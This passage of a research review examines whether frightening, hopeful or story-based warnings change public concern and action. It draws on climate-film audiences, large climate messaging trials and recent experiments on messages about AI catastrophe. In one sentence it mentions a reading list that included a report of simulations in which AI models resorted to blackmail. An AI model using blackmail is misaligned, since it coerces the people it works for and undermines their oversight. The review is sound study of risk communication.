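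The kind of action viewers intend to take matters as much as how many intend to act. After watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, 44% of the Norwich viewers said they would try to do more for the climate than they already did, and another 25% said they would try small things such as driving less. Only 2.7% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. The action people mentioned most in the discussion groups was recycling, which does little about climate change.

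Preventing AI catastrophe has no equivalent of recycling, and campaigners mostly ask for political action, which hardly any of the Norwich viewers chose. In *Lights, camera... action?*, a study of the climate film *The Age of Stupid*, Howell (2011) counts a sense of agency, much the same as efficacy, among the most important influences on whether people act for the environment. *The Day After Tomorrow* suggested no action to its viewers, one of whom said it made people feel they should act and then "finished without telling you what you could actually do". About 15% of the Norwich viewers said they would like to act but did not know enough about how.

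An AI film could fix this with a few lines before the credits, but they would have to name an action that viewers believe would matter. The timing of the website visits suggests that campaigners should also have information ready before the film opens, while interest is rising.

### The argument from remembered destruction

The campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that nuclear films are a poor guide to AI because their audiences had real destruction to remember. They believe that warnings of extinction from AI fail partly because people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. *The Day After* might seem to be a counterexample, since most of its viewers had never faced nuclear war, but they reply that nuclear destruction was not remote from experience in 1983. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki,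 and millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

The argument uses memory to explain the success of *The Day After*, but that success is doubtful. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the film affected both public opinion and policy, and cite Schofield and Pavelchak. That study found greater salience and stronger intentions to act, but also a weaker sense of efficacy. The telephone surveys found no shift in views on weapons, and the evidence that the film influenced Reagan's policy is weak.

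Nuclear war in 1983 also differed from AI now in ways other than memory. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. The freeze movement already had local groups and a simple demand, and by 1982 as many as eight in ten people supported it in some polls. Viewers who wanted to act could find a meeting nearby. Any of these things could have increased viewers' intention to act, whether or not they remembered the war.

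Concern rose among viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich, though none of them had lived through a sudden ice age. A film can therefore raise concern, at least briefly, even if viewers remember no similar disaster. Memory might make the effect larger or longer-lasting, but the studies of *The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow* addressed different questions, so they cannot show whether it does. A better test would have compared viewers of *The Day After* who were old enough to remember the war with those born after it.

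The argument is stronger when applied to how likely viewers think a disaster is. Viewers of *The Day After* already knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* had no comparable knowledge, and many came out less sure that climate change would happen. AI films are more like *The Day After Tomorrow*, since few viewers can tell which of a fictional machine's abilities are real.

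But this advantage comes from knowing that something is possible rather than from remembering it. Most Americans in 1983 knew about Hiroshima from photographs and lessons, as Trippenbach and colleagues' mention of school suggests. Film-makers can supply this kind of knowledge. The Norwich viewer who could not tell truth from Hollywood thought the film would have had more impact if people had known how scientific it was. An AI film could separate what AI systems have already done in tests from what the writers made up, for instance in a short note at the end.

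Familiar surroundings may also have some of the effect that Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to memory. *The Day After* showed farms, a university hospital and a wedding in the Midwest, and its makers wanted viewers to see people like themselves. Some viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich felt distant from events set mostly among American landmarks, and one said the film made the danger seem "a million miles away". An AI film can be set in a town like its viewers' own, even though it can't give them a memory of disaster.

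## Trials of frightening and hopeful climate messages

Campaigners and researchers have argued for years over whether it helps to frighten people about climate change. *Wages of Fear* (McQueen, 2018) explains that fear is attractive because it could make a slow, abstract problem more salient. Critics reply that messages of doom make people give up, look away or stop believing in the problem. Researchers have tested these claims in some very large experiments, although most of the messages were short texts with little entertainment value.

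### Where the claim came from

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), the paper that critics of frightening messages cite most, reports two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention but generally failed to engage people personally, while unthreatening ones related to everyday concerns did better. The paper, which has 1,238 citations in Scopus, is often used to support the stronger claim that frightening messages put people off.

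The Norwegian psychologist Per Espen Stoknes spread the stronger claim in his book *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming*. He argues that people are averse to messages of doom, and that constant talk of a coming climate hell has helped cause public inaction. Research by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this some experimental support by finding that dire messages increased scepticism among people who believed strongly that the world is just. Big Think's *Study Finds That Fear Won't Don't Do It* describes the research as a reason to talk less about the threat and more about realistic policies.

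The argument over frightening climate messages intensified in July 2017, when the journalist David Wallace-Wells described worst-case warming in *New York* magazine. The climate scientist Michael Mann and two co-writers replied in *The Washington Post* that fear does not motivate people and often makes them disengage. Chapman, Lickel and Markowitz (2017) then examined the evidence in *Reassessing emotion in climate change communication* and found little for either side.

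The case against using fear in climate messages relied mainly on two papers. One, by O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, reported studies with fewer than 100 participants each. The other reported a large survey that correlated the emotions people already felt about climate change with their views on policy, so it cannot show the effect of messages meant to make people hopeful or afraid.

Chapman and colleagues also object to assuming that each emotion has a fixed effect, with fear producing avoidance and hope producing action. Anger, for example, seldom leads to aggression, and is the emotion most strongly associated with trying to correct an injustice. Fear can make people look for information, as it did in a health study they cite, where those who searched more were also more confident that a response would work. An AI film that offers no solution could therefore still prompt a worried viewer to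 look for one, and what she finds may matter more than how the film ends.

They added that the same message can make one person hopeful and another angry, and that almost nobody had followed people's reactions over time. They concluded only that the evidence could not settle whether fear works.

### The 63-country trial

The trial by Vlasceanu and colleagues is the largest test of a doom message so far. They chose eleven interventions from 36 that behavioural scientists had proposed. One was the negative-emotion text. The others were:

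- information about recent disasters in the participant's own region
- a letter to a child who would read it in 2055
- a letter from the participant's own future self
- examples of successful collective action
- the scientific consensus
- the true extent of public concern
- the growing number of people taking action
- an invitation to work together
- a warning that climate change threatens the national way of life
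- an appeal to national loyalty

The negative-emotion text said that climate change was moving faster and would do more harm than scientists had expected. Part of its wording closely follows the Wallace-Wells article that started the 2017 dispute, so the trial came close to testing that article.

| Outcome | Effect of the negative-emotion text | Most effective intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | No fall on average | Disasters in the participant's region, +2.3 points |
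| Support for climate policy (0–100) | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief | Letter to a child, +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | +12.1%, with a rise even among sceptics | The negative-emotion text |
| Pages completed to plant trees (0–8) | A fall | None did better than the control text |

Both supporters and critics of frightening messages can cite this trial, because the frightening text led to the most sharing of the eleven interventions but to less tree planting than no intervention.

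The result for sharing covers only whether participants said they would post a tip about eating less meat and dairy, and it excludes the third of the sample who did not use social media.

The fall in tree planting is weak evidence against frightening messages in particular, because the letter to a child and the invitation to work together also reduced planting, and neither aimed to frighten anyone. A shortage of time may explain the fall. People who had agreed to share something may also have felt they had done their part, although in every group, those willing to share planted more trees than those who were not. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that vivid accounts of the damage may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, which would be a loss of efficacy.

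In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for American participants. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

Donations are in one respect a better test than tree planting of whether people will make a sacrifice, because giving money takes almost no time. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Impatience could explain why people planted fewer trees in the earlier trial, but it is a poor explanation for why donations didn't increase in this one.

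### Hope, fear and feeling

Hopeful messages may not be a reliable alternative to frightening ones. Chapman and colleagues cite experiments by Hornsey and Fielding in which optimistic messages about climate change appeared to make people less motivated to help reduce it. Good news can reassure people that others are already dealing with the problem.

Direct comparisons of fear and hope have produced conflicting results. In *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024), frightening messages did more than hopeful ones to make people recognise climate change as a problem and feel involved in it, provided the messages placed the consequences in the near future. *Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents* found that fear did less than hope to encourage the behaviour pupils reported. It followed 1,730 pupils at nine Chinese middle schools through a two-week climate course, in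 which some had only lectures and others also watched videos that aroused fear, hope or both.

The school study is closer to real media because it used video and lasted longer than one session. However, the pupils reported their own behaviour, and frightened pupils may judge the same efforts more harshly. Both results could also be true, since a person can see a problem more clearly and still do less about it.

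*The role of emotion in climate change communication* comes closer than most studies to testing whether a lively warning works better than a sober one. In the experiment, 3,463 people listened to a control recording or to one of six audio messages about climate change and extreme weather. The messages varied in how emotional the words were and how emotionally the speaker read them. All six increased belief, worry and support for government action by about the same amount. But people were more willing to share the neutral text when the speaker read it with feeling.

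If entertaining AI warnings work the same way, making a warning entertaining would help it spread but would not make each listener more concerned. The comparison is limited, though, because using an emotional voice changes a message much less than turning a report into a thriller.

The newest meta-analysis, by Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch of the University of Geneva, looks more favourable to emotion. It combined 71 studies of climate messages with 216,000 participants. Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study* reports that images and emotional stories motivated people more than scientific evidence did. But "emotion" here covers far more than fear. According to Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*, the stronger approaches included messages that inspired wonder at nature. This fits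 the result for awe in the waterfall videos by Skurka, Eng and Oliver, though warnings about AI have no obvious equivalent to such scenes.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans to see which increased public, political and financial advocacy on climate change. The most consistently effective was a hopeful message telling people that they could succeed by acting together and that taking part would feel good. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Unlike the optimism in Hornsey and Fielding's experiments, this message gives people a reason to join in, which may be why it did not simply reassure them.

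Fear and dread may also have different effects. Gradidge (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 British adults how strongly they felt ten emotions. Those who felt more fear supported climate policy more, and those who felt more dread supported it less, but none of the emotions predicted action. The sample was small and the findings are correlational. If they hold up, a film that presents an AI takeover as a danger people can still avoid should win more support for regulation than one that presents it as fate.

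### Letters from the future

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few trials to give people the same warning as a sober report and as a story. The participants, American parents with a child aged 15 or under, all saw two versions of 2050, one in which society had done little about climate change and one in which it had adopted strong policies.

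The study randomly assigned parents to one of three formats. One group read a formal policy document. A second read AI-written letters in which a stranger described daily life in each future. A third read AI-written letters in the voice of the parent's own child, using the child's name, age, gender and location. Parents then rated a package of climate policies and chose whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The table shows how the letters compared with the policy document.

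| Outcome | Letters from a stranger | Letters from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 (scale points) | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Support for the policy package (seven-point scale) | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Share of parents who donated (percentage points) | +3 | +4 |
| Perceived likelihood of the good future (seven-point scale) | −0.42 | −0.30 |

The letters made parents feel more for people in 2050, but left their fear, hope, guilt and motivation to act about the same. The differences in policy support and donations could easily be due to chance. The confidence intervals for policy support rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points. Those for donations are wider and include a gain of 9 or 10 percentage points, so the letters may have had a useful effect on giving that the trial was too small to detect.

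Making the letters personal had no additional effect. By contrast, in experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a story about the reader's own life considerably changed attitudes to satellite security. Their participants helped to write the story, and few of them had a settled view of the subject. In the 63-country trial, people who wrote a letter to a future child also became more supportive of climate policy. Putting the reasons into their own words may persuade people more than reading someone else's. If so, films are at a disadvantage, because their audiences only watch.

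The most surprising result is the fall in the perceived likelihood of the good future. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that showing two contrasting futures together may make the better one seem less achievable. But the policy document also described both, so the contrast alone cannot explain the difference. Something about the letters must have mattered too. Perhaps their detailed picture of a solved problem sounded too good to be true. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, fiction that shows people surviving advanced AI, such as the second ending of *AI 2027*, could make survival seem less likely than a dry report would.

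One serious weakness of the trial is that, by design, the analysis included only parents who had opened both scenarios, 1,654 of the 2,422 who passed the quality checks. There were 659 in the report group, but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups began at equal size, about 82% of the report readers opened both scenarios, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter readers. The remaining groups may therefore differ in ways that random assignment would have evened out. Parents who persisted with the letters may already have cared more about the climate, which would make the lack of an effect more striking. The lower rates for the letters are also evidence against the idea that stories always hold attention better than reports, although parents in the personalised group had to enter details about their child first.

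### From climate to AI

Climate change and AI catastrophe both lie partly in the future, need action by many people and governments, and are politically disputed. The success of the message about acting together is therefore the climate result most likely to apply to AI, because people may doubt that one person's effort can matter to either problem. Brosch's review of research on emotions and collective climate action similarly finds that emotions people share as a group can override a feeling of individual powerlessness. Politics may be less of an obstacle than campaigners fear, since the messages Voelkel and colleagues tested worked about equally well across party lines.

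Climate change and AI catastrophe differ in timing. Many AI warnings, including *AI 2027*, put the catastrophe only a few years away. Frightening messages did better than hopeful ones when the climate threat was near, so they may have more of an advantage for AI, at least in getting people to recognise a problem.

Climate change has also had decades more news coverage than AI. Participants in the 63-country trial rated their belief in climate change at 85.7 out of 100 on average, which left little room for it to increase. Most people can still learn something new from warnings about AI, so those warnings might have larger effects on belief.

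They will also reach more people who doubt the danger, and the negative-emotion text reduced support for climate policy among doubters. Whether this would happen with AI depends on why people doubt. Most climate sceptics have heard the argument many times and rejected it, and a frightening text may seem to them like the same argument again. Many people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may never have considered it, so they could respond more like the uncertain participants in the climate trial, whose beliefs were the easiest to change.

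Climate campaigners can point to visible damage. The intervention that most increased belief in climate change named two recent disasters in the participant's region, such as a hurricane or a heat wave, then asked how climate change would affect their family and community. AI campaigners can't point to a past disaster on the scale of the one they warn about. They can describe smaller incidents, but a listener has to accept an argument linking those to extinction.

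No personal habit reduces the risk from AI in the way that eating less meat reduces emissions, but this may matter less than it seems. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. In the Geneva meta-analysis, appeals to individual and collective responsibility had little or no effect.

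## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

A few researchers have tested warnings about AI itself, so the evidence no longer has to come entirely from warnings about smoking, nuclear war or climate change. The five most relevant studies, all run since 2023, used headlines, articles, very short stories and brief slogans, but no film or comedy. None compares an entertaining warning with a sober one that has the same content, so the studies can measure how a warning about AI affects its readers, but not whether entertainment strengthens or weakens that effect.

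### One frightening reading session

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of human-like descriptions of AI, included a separate "Doomsday" group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views of AI at all. The group read seven or eight pages from three published pieces: a white paper on catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. It started with 100 Americans, none with a background in computer science, and 97 remained after a comprehension test.

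Afterward, these readers had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The study measures the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the answers are if the reading changed people's views than if it did not. The factor was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. Bayes factors don't measure how large a change was.

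Views on whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. Those answers were seven times more likely if the articles had no effect than if they had one. The articles seem to have made people think worse of AI without changing how they expect it to affect human work.

The result was inconclusive on losing control of AI, the question closest to catastrophe. This may be partly because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading to avoid repetition. People were first asked whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions and decisions, which is hard to deny, and afterwards whether they agreed that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement could therefore stay level even if the articles had made people much more worried.

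The safety-testing questions also changed, and the change itself may have led people to express less confidence. The results are more trustworthy for the questions about AI's effect on society and about human workers, which had the same wording both times.

These are still before-and-after results with no comparison group. The 718 other participants who read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions could have served as one. Subtracting their changes from the Doomsday group's would remove any effect of the wording or of answering twice.

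The experiment with those 718 people came closest to testing style. Some read that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", while others read the same information in plainer technical language. The wording made little or no difference to their views, and the researchers suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. Human-like verbs are a small part of what makes a story entertaining, so this result is weak evidence about films. It is, however, consistent with the experiments on stories, in which content accounted for much of the effect.

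Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a smaller pilot, with 100 participants, which also found that views of AI are easy to change. Short explanations of AI risk raised both concern and support for regulation. Wilson argues that outreach is the most urgent cause in AI safety, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

### The finite pool of worry

If warnings do make people more afraid of an AI catastrophe, they might also make people care less about other problems. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies judge risks, quotes two prominent complaints of this kind from 2023. An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought people worried about extinction from AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and neglected the rest.

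Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that popular culture distracts the public from what AI can currently do. One pointed out that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it lends itself to vivid thought experiments, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, to a charismatic animal. People care much more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça argue that, in the same way, people care more about a threat like Skynet than about climate change.

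Their argument also assumes that people can worry only so much, an idea they take from the psychologist Elke Weber, who wrote in 2010 that people have a "finite pool of worry". Attention is scarce, so worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for others. On this view, an exciting film about killer machines uses up concern that should go to the climate.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish changes in worry that come from new evidence from those that come from something else, such as a film with appealing actors. They accept that a film can do good without offering evidence. If people worry too little about the climate, a gripping drama could bring their worry closer to what the facts warrant.

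But the same could be true of AI. Whether Skynet attracts too much worry depends on how likely the real danger is and how soon it could arrive, and Agar and Vilaça say they do not estimate either. They also have no data on whether people who start worrying about AI stop worrying about the climate. They point out that more than eight billion people can share the worrying, so the limit on worry is less severe for humanity than for any one person.

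### Doom headlines and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people take AI's present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, less seriously. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were from the United States except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

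In one study, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the items from real news in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. This suited their purpose, but it removed the differences in style that a study of entertainment would need.

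Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened (impact). The table shows how much the doom headlines changed these ratings, in scale points, compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (significant) | not asked | +0.25 (significant) |
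| The same (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (significant) | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance.

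Reading the five short news items made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising ratings by about 6 or 7% of the length of the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the increase was about half as large as a share of the scale's length, and it was not significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi describe the result as greater concern, but they asked participants what AI might do rather than how worried they felt.

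The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 repeated the question with a larger sample and found a small rise instead. Judging from its p-value, that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, which counts against a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but leaves a fall of 0.1 possible. Study 1 found the opposite of distraction, as the doom headlines made AI seem more capable of causing present harms too.

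In Study 3, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. It is odd to rate the end of humanity as no more significant than biased decisions, and some people may have rated its impact lower because they did not believe it would happen.

These results are good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that reading about doom immediately makes a person care less about bias. They are weaker evidence against a finite pool of worry, the idea that more worry about one problem leaves less for others. People can give every problem a high score on a rating scale, but limited attention forces them to choose. Concern about other problems might also fall slowly, over months of films and news coverage. The published analysis also does not cover the climate, the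 subject that Agar and Vilaça think is losing out.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence that messages about AI catastrophe don't distract individuals from present risks, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry with ten staff working on AI can't assign all of them full-time to both present and long-term risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

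### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

In 2023 Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested whether the tone of a warning about AI affects how people respond. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group that read none of them. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

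| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived level of existential risk (1–7) | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three; highest after the hope article, but the three did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
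| Intention to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

About 9% of people who read the fear article called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

The fear article would probably have raised perceived risk more if people had found it more believable. Readers who felt more fear saw more risk, but they also rated this article as less credible than the others, which offset part of the increase. In an entertaining version, invented characters and spectacle might frighten people more but also give them more reasons to doubt it. This is a guess, because Roniger's articles had neither.

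Average support for regulation was highest in the group that read the hope article, but the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance. Some readers have concluded that hope builds more support for regulation than fear does, but the experiment doesn't show this. With about 300 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if d was at least about 0.23.

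Roniger's analysis suggests why a hopeful article might increase support for regulation. People who read the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and people who thought so were more likely to support it. The belief that a remedy will work is called response efficacy, and it was the part of efficacy that helped most in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis of fear appeals. More fearful people were also more likely to support regulation, so the best message might frighten people about the danger and offer a specific remedy.

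The mixed article came close to that description but did not come first on any outcome. This counts slightly against Nabi and Green's theory of emotional flow, which favours a move from fear to hope. But the theory is about stories, and an article may not move readers from one emotion to another in the same way.

The evidence for the explanations is weaker than the evidence for the differences between groups. Participants were randomly assigned an article, but not how much fear they felt or how credible they found it. People who already favoured a pause may have been more easily frightened. Roniger also wrote only one article for each tone, so the articles may differ in clarity or quality of argument as well as in emotion. She has said that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and advises caution.

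Republicans saw more risk than other participants but were less willing to support regulation. For them at least, a film that raised perceived risk would not necessarily lead to support for regulation.

### One victim or many

Films about catastrophe usually follow a few people, while reports give numbers. For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward compared these two approaches using short texts about AI. Her team prepared two versions of each text, one about a single named or described victim and the other giving statistics on the scale of the problem. The subjects were biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. ChatGPT drafted the stories, and the researchers edited them to keep length and tone similar.

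The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose after every story, but more after those with an individual victim. Of the five studies, this one comes closest to varying how a danger is described while keeping the danger the same. It still does not isolate the effect of entertainment, because a sad news item about one person is not meant to be enjoyed, and replacing statistics with a victim also changes the information.

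The advantage of the individual victim was small, at 0.06 points on the concern scale (p = 0.016). If the two groups were of equal size, that corresponds to an effect size of at most about 0.11. Stories about individuals are therefore a poor explanation for any large effect a film might have.

Vividness seems to account for most of that small difference, about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid. How controllable the risk seemed explained almost nothing. A caption in the team's published summary says the stories about individuals were less vivid, but this is probably a mistake, because vividness could then explain the difference only if duller stories worried people more. Participants rated both vividness and concern after reading, so people who were already alarmed may have remembered the story as more vivid.

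The most compelling story described a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only story about an invented future event, while the others drew on news reports. This suggests that fiction can worry people about a danger that has not happened yet. But a nerve agent attack is a familiar horror, and one victim can represent it well. It is much harder to represent extinction through one death, because extinction differs from other disasters in leaving no survivors.

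Research on charity explains why Ward expected an individual to matter. *Compassion Fade* describes an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people could contribute to life-saving treatment for one sick child or for a group of eight, with the same sum needed for either. People tend to feel more distress and compassion for a single identified victim than for a group, perhaps because they form a clearer impression of one person.

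Later charity studies are less favourable to appeals about individual victims. *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find that appeals about one victim work better than appeals about many. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifiable victims made people more emotional, but three experiments found no increase in willingness to donate and another found a decrease. Ward's result is compatible with these findings because she measured concern, which is closer to emotion than to giving. The extra concern she found may not lead to action.

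AI campaigners mostly want laws rather than donations. According to *The elusive power of the individual victim*, earlier studies generally found that describing a single victim was better at raising donations, while describing a group was better at raising support for policies. This may be because people can see one death as bad luck but are more likely to blame the rules when many people die. A drama about one family might therefore make people worry about AI but do little to build support for a treaty.

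News about one identifiable victim seems to have turned public attention to AI policy when summits and open letters had not. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero for most of the period. Searches for both "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply in August 2025, when the news covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

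The comparison is suggestive at best. Search data measure curiosity rather than support, and news coverage of a lawsuit naturally mentions regulation. Raine's death was also real and recent, and parents could imagine it happening in their own homes, none of which is true of a fictional victim of a future catastrophe.

### Existential risk against other AI worries

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, also compared messages about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, weighting the answers to match the population. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

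The method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. On average, a person saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme about ten times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared roughly 3,540 times. If people had chosen at random, each message would have been "best" about 890 times and "worst" equally often.

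In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared about 3,500 times and was chosen as best 500 times and worst 1,200 times would score about −0.2. This method is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if asked about them one by one, which the rating scales that Hoes and Gilardi used do poorly.

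Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health. Messages about existential risk ranked last. They were worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth. A gap this consistent is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

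Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, and that a movement built around it could even be counterproductive. Their survey supports only the narrower claim that people find other AI messages more motivating. It cannot show that a message about existential risk lowers concern or willingness to act, because it had no control group without messages.

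Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition on AI regulation without seeing any message, 20% after a message about jobs and 14% after one about extinction. The extinction message persuades an extra four people in every hundred to sign, but it would still lose to the jobs message in a best-worst test. Each question in the test produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores across the 18 messages must sum to zero. Some would therefore be negative even if all 18 messages persuaded people, and some would be positive even if all 18 put people off.

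People were also predicting their own behaviour, and they may do this as badly as the students who predicted reactions to gruesome health booklets. The jobs theme, for example, won the test but may produce less political action than its score suggests. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

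Trippenbach and colleagues also tested only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of what could be said about it, and they acknowledge that they tested few messages and no images. They found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation, but a single sentence leaves little room to vary the presentation. The message most like a story was a line from someone who had used AI as a therapist until it made them doubt what was real. It did badly enough to lower the average for the mental health messages. Ward's stories were longer and had a victim readers could picture, so the two results need not conflict.

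The middling score for weapons of mass destruction is relevant because AI could cause a catastrophe through such weapons. Together with the nerve-agent story in Ward's experiment, it suggests that people respond better to a disaster with a recognisable cause than to extinction in general. Trippenbach and colleagues think the score reflected current worries about security, so world events may have raised it.

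They suggest that existential risk scored low because of defensiveness about death, as described by terror management theory, its lack of connection to people's own lives, and exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Someone with this bias may find *AI 2027* unrealistic because its AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. These explanations are plausible, but the survey tested none of them, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that they apply to AI. People may also have ranked existential risk last because they think it unlikely, or because they can't see how a petition would stop it.

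Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to build support around jobs and children, then turn it into rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They recognise that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. In that case, a message that drew a weaker response but made a more relevant demand could have done more to prevent a catastrophe.

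An ordinary randomised experiment could measure what the ranking leaves out by showing some people a message about extinction, some a message about jobs and others nothing, then counting how many in each group sign a petition. A fourth group could see an entertaining version of the extinction message, to test the effect of its form. Hoes and Gilardi already included a petition as an outcome in their first experiment, but their article concentrates on ratings of what AI might do.

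## Science-fiction viewing and beliefs about AI

Participants in those experiments read the warnings in minutes, but most had already spent many hours with fiction about AI, often since childhood. Films may therefore have shaped their beliefs long before the experiments.

### Cultivation theory

The communication researcher George Gerbner began developing cultivation theory in the late 1960s to explain how television affects people who watch a lot of it. According to the theory, long exposure to a recurring picture of the world, rather than any single programme, shifts what viewers take to be normal or likely. For instance, television drama contains far more violent crime than ordinary life does, so the theory predicts that heavy viewers will overestimate their own chance of being attacked.

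A one-session experiment would miss most of such an effect. Suppose that a lifetime of robot films has raised everyone's concern about AI by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that one more clip adds 0.2 points. If a researcher shows the clip to a random half of the participants, the two halves will differ by only about 0.2 points, which is probably too small to detect. The comparison won't show the 10-point rise because both halves grew up with the same films.

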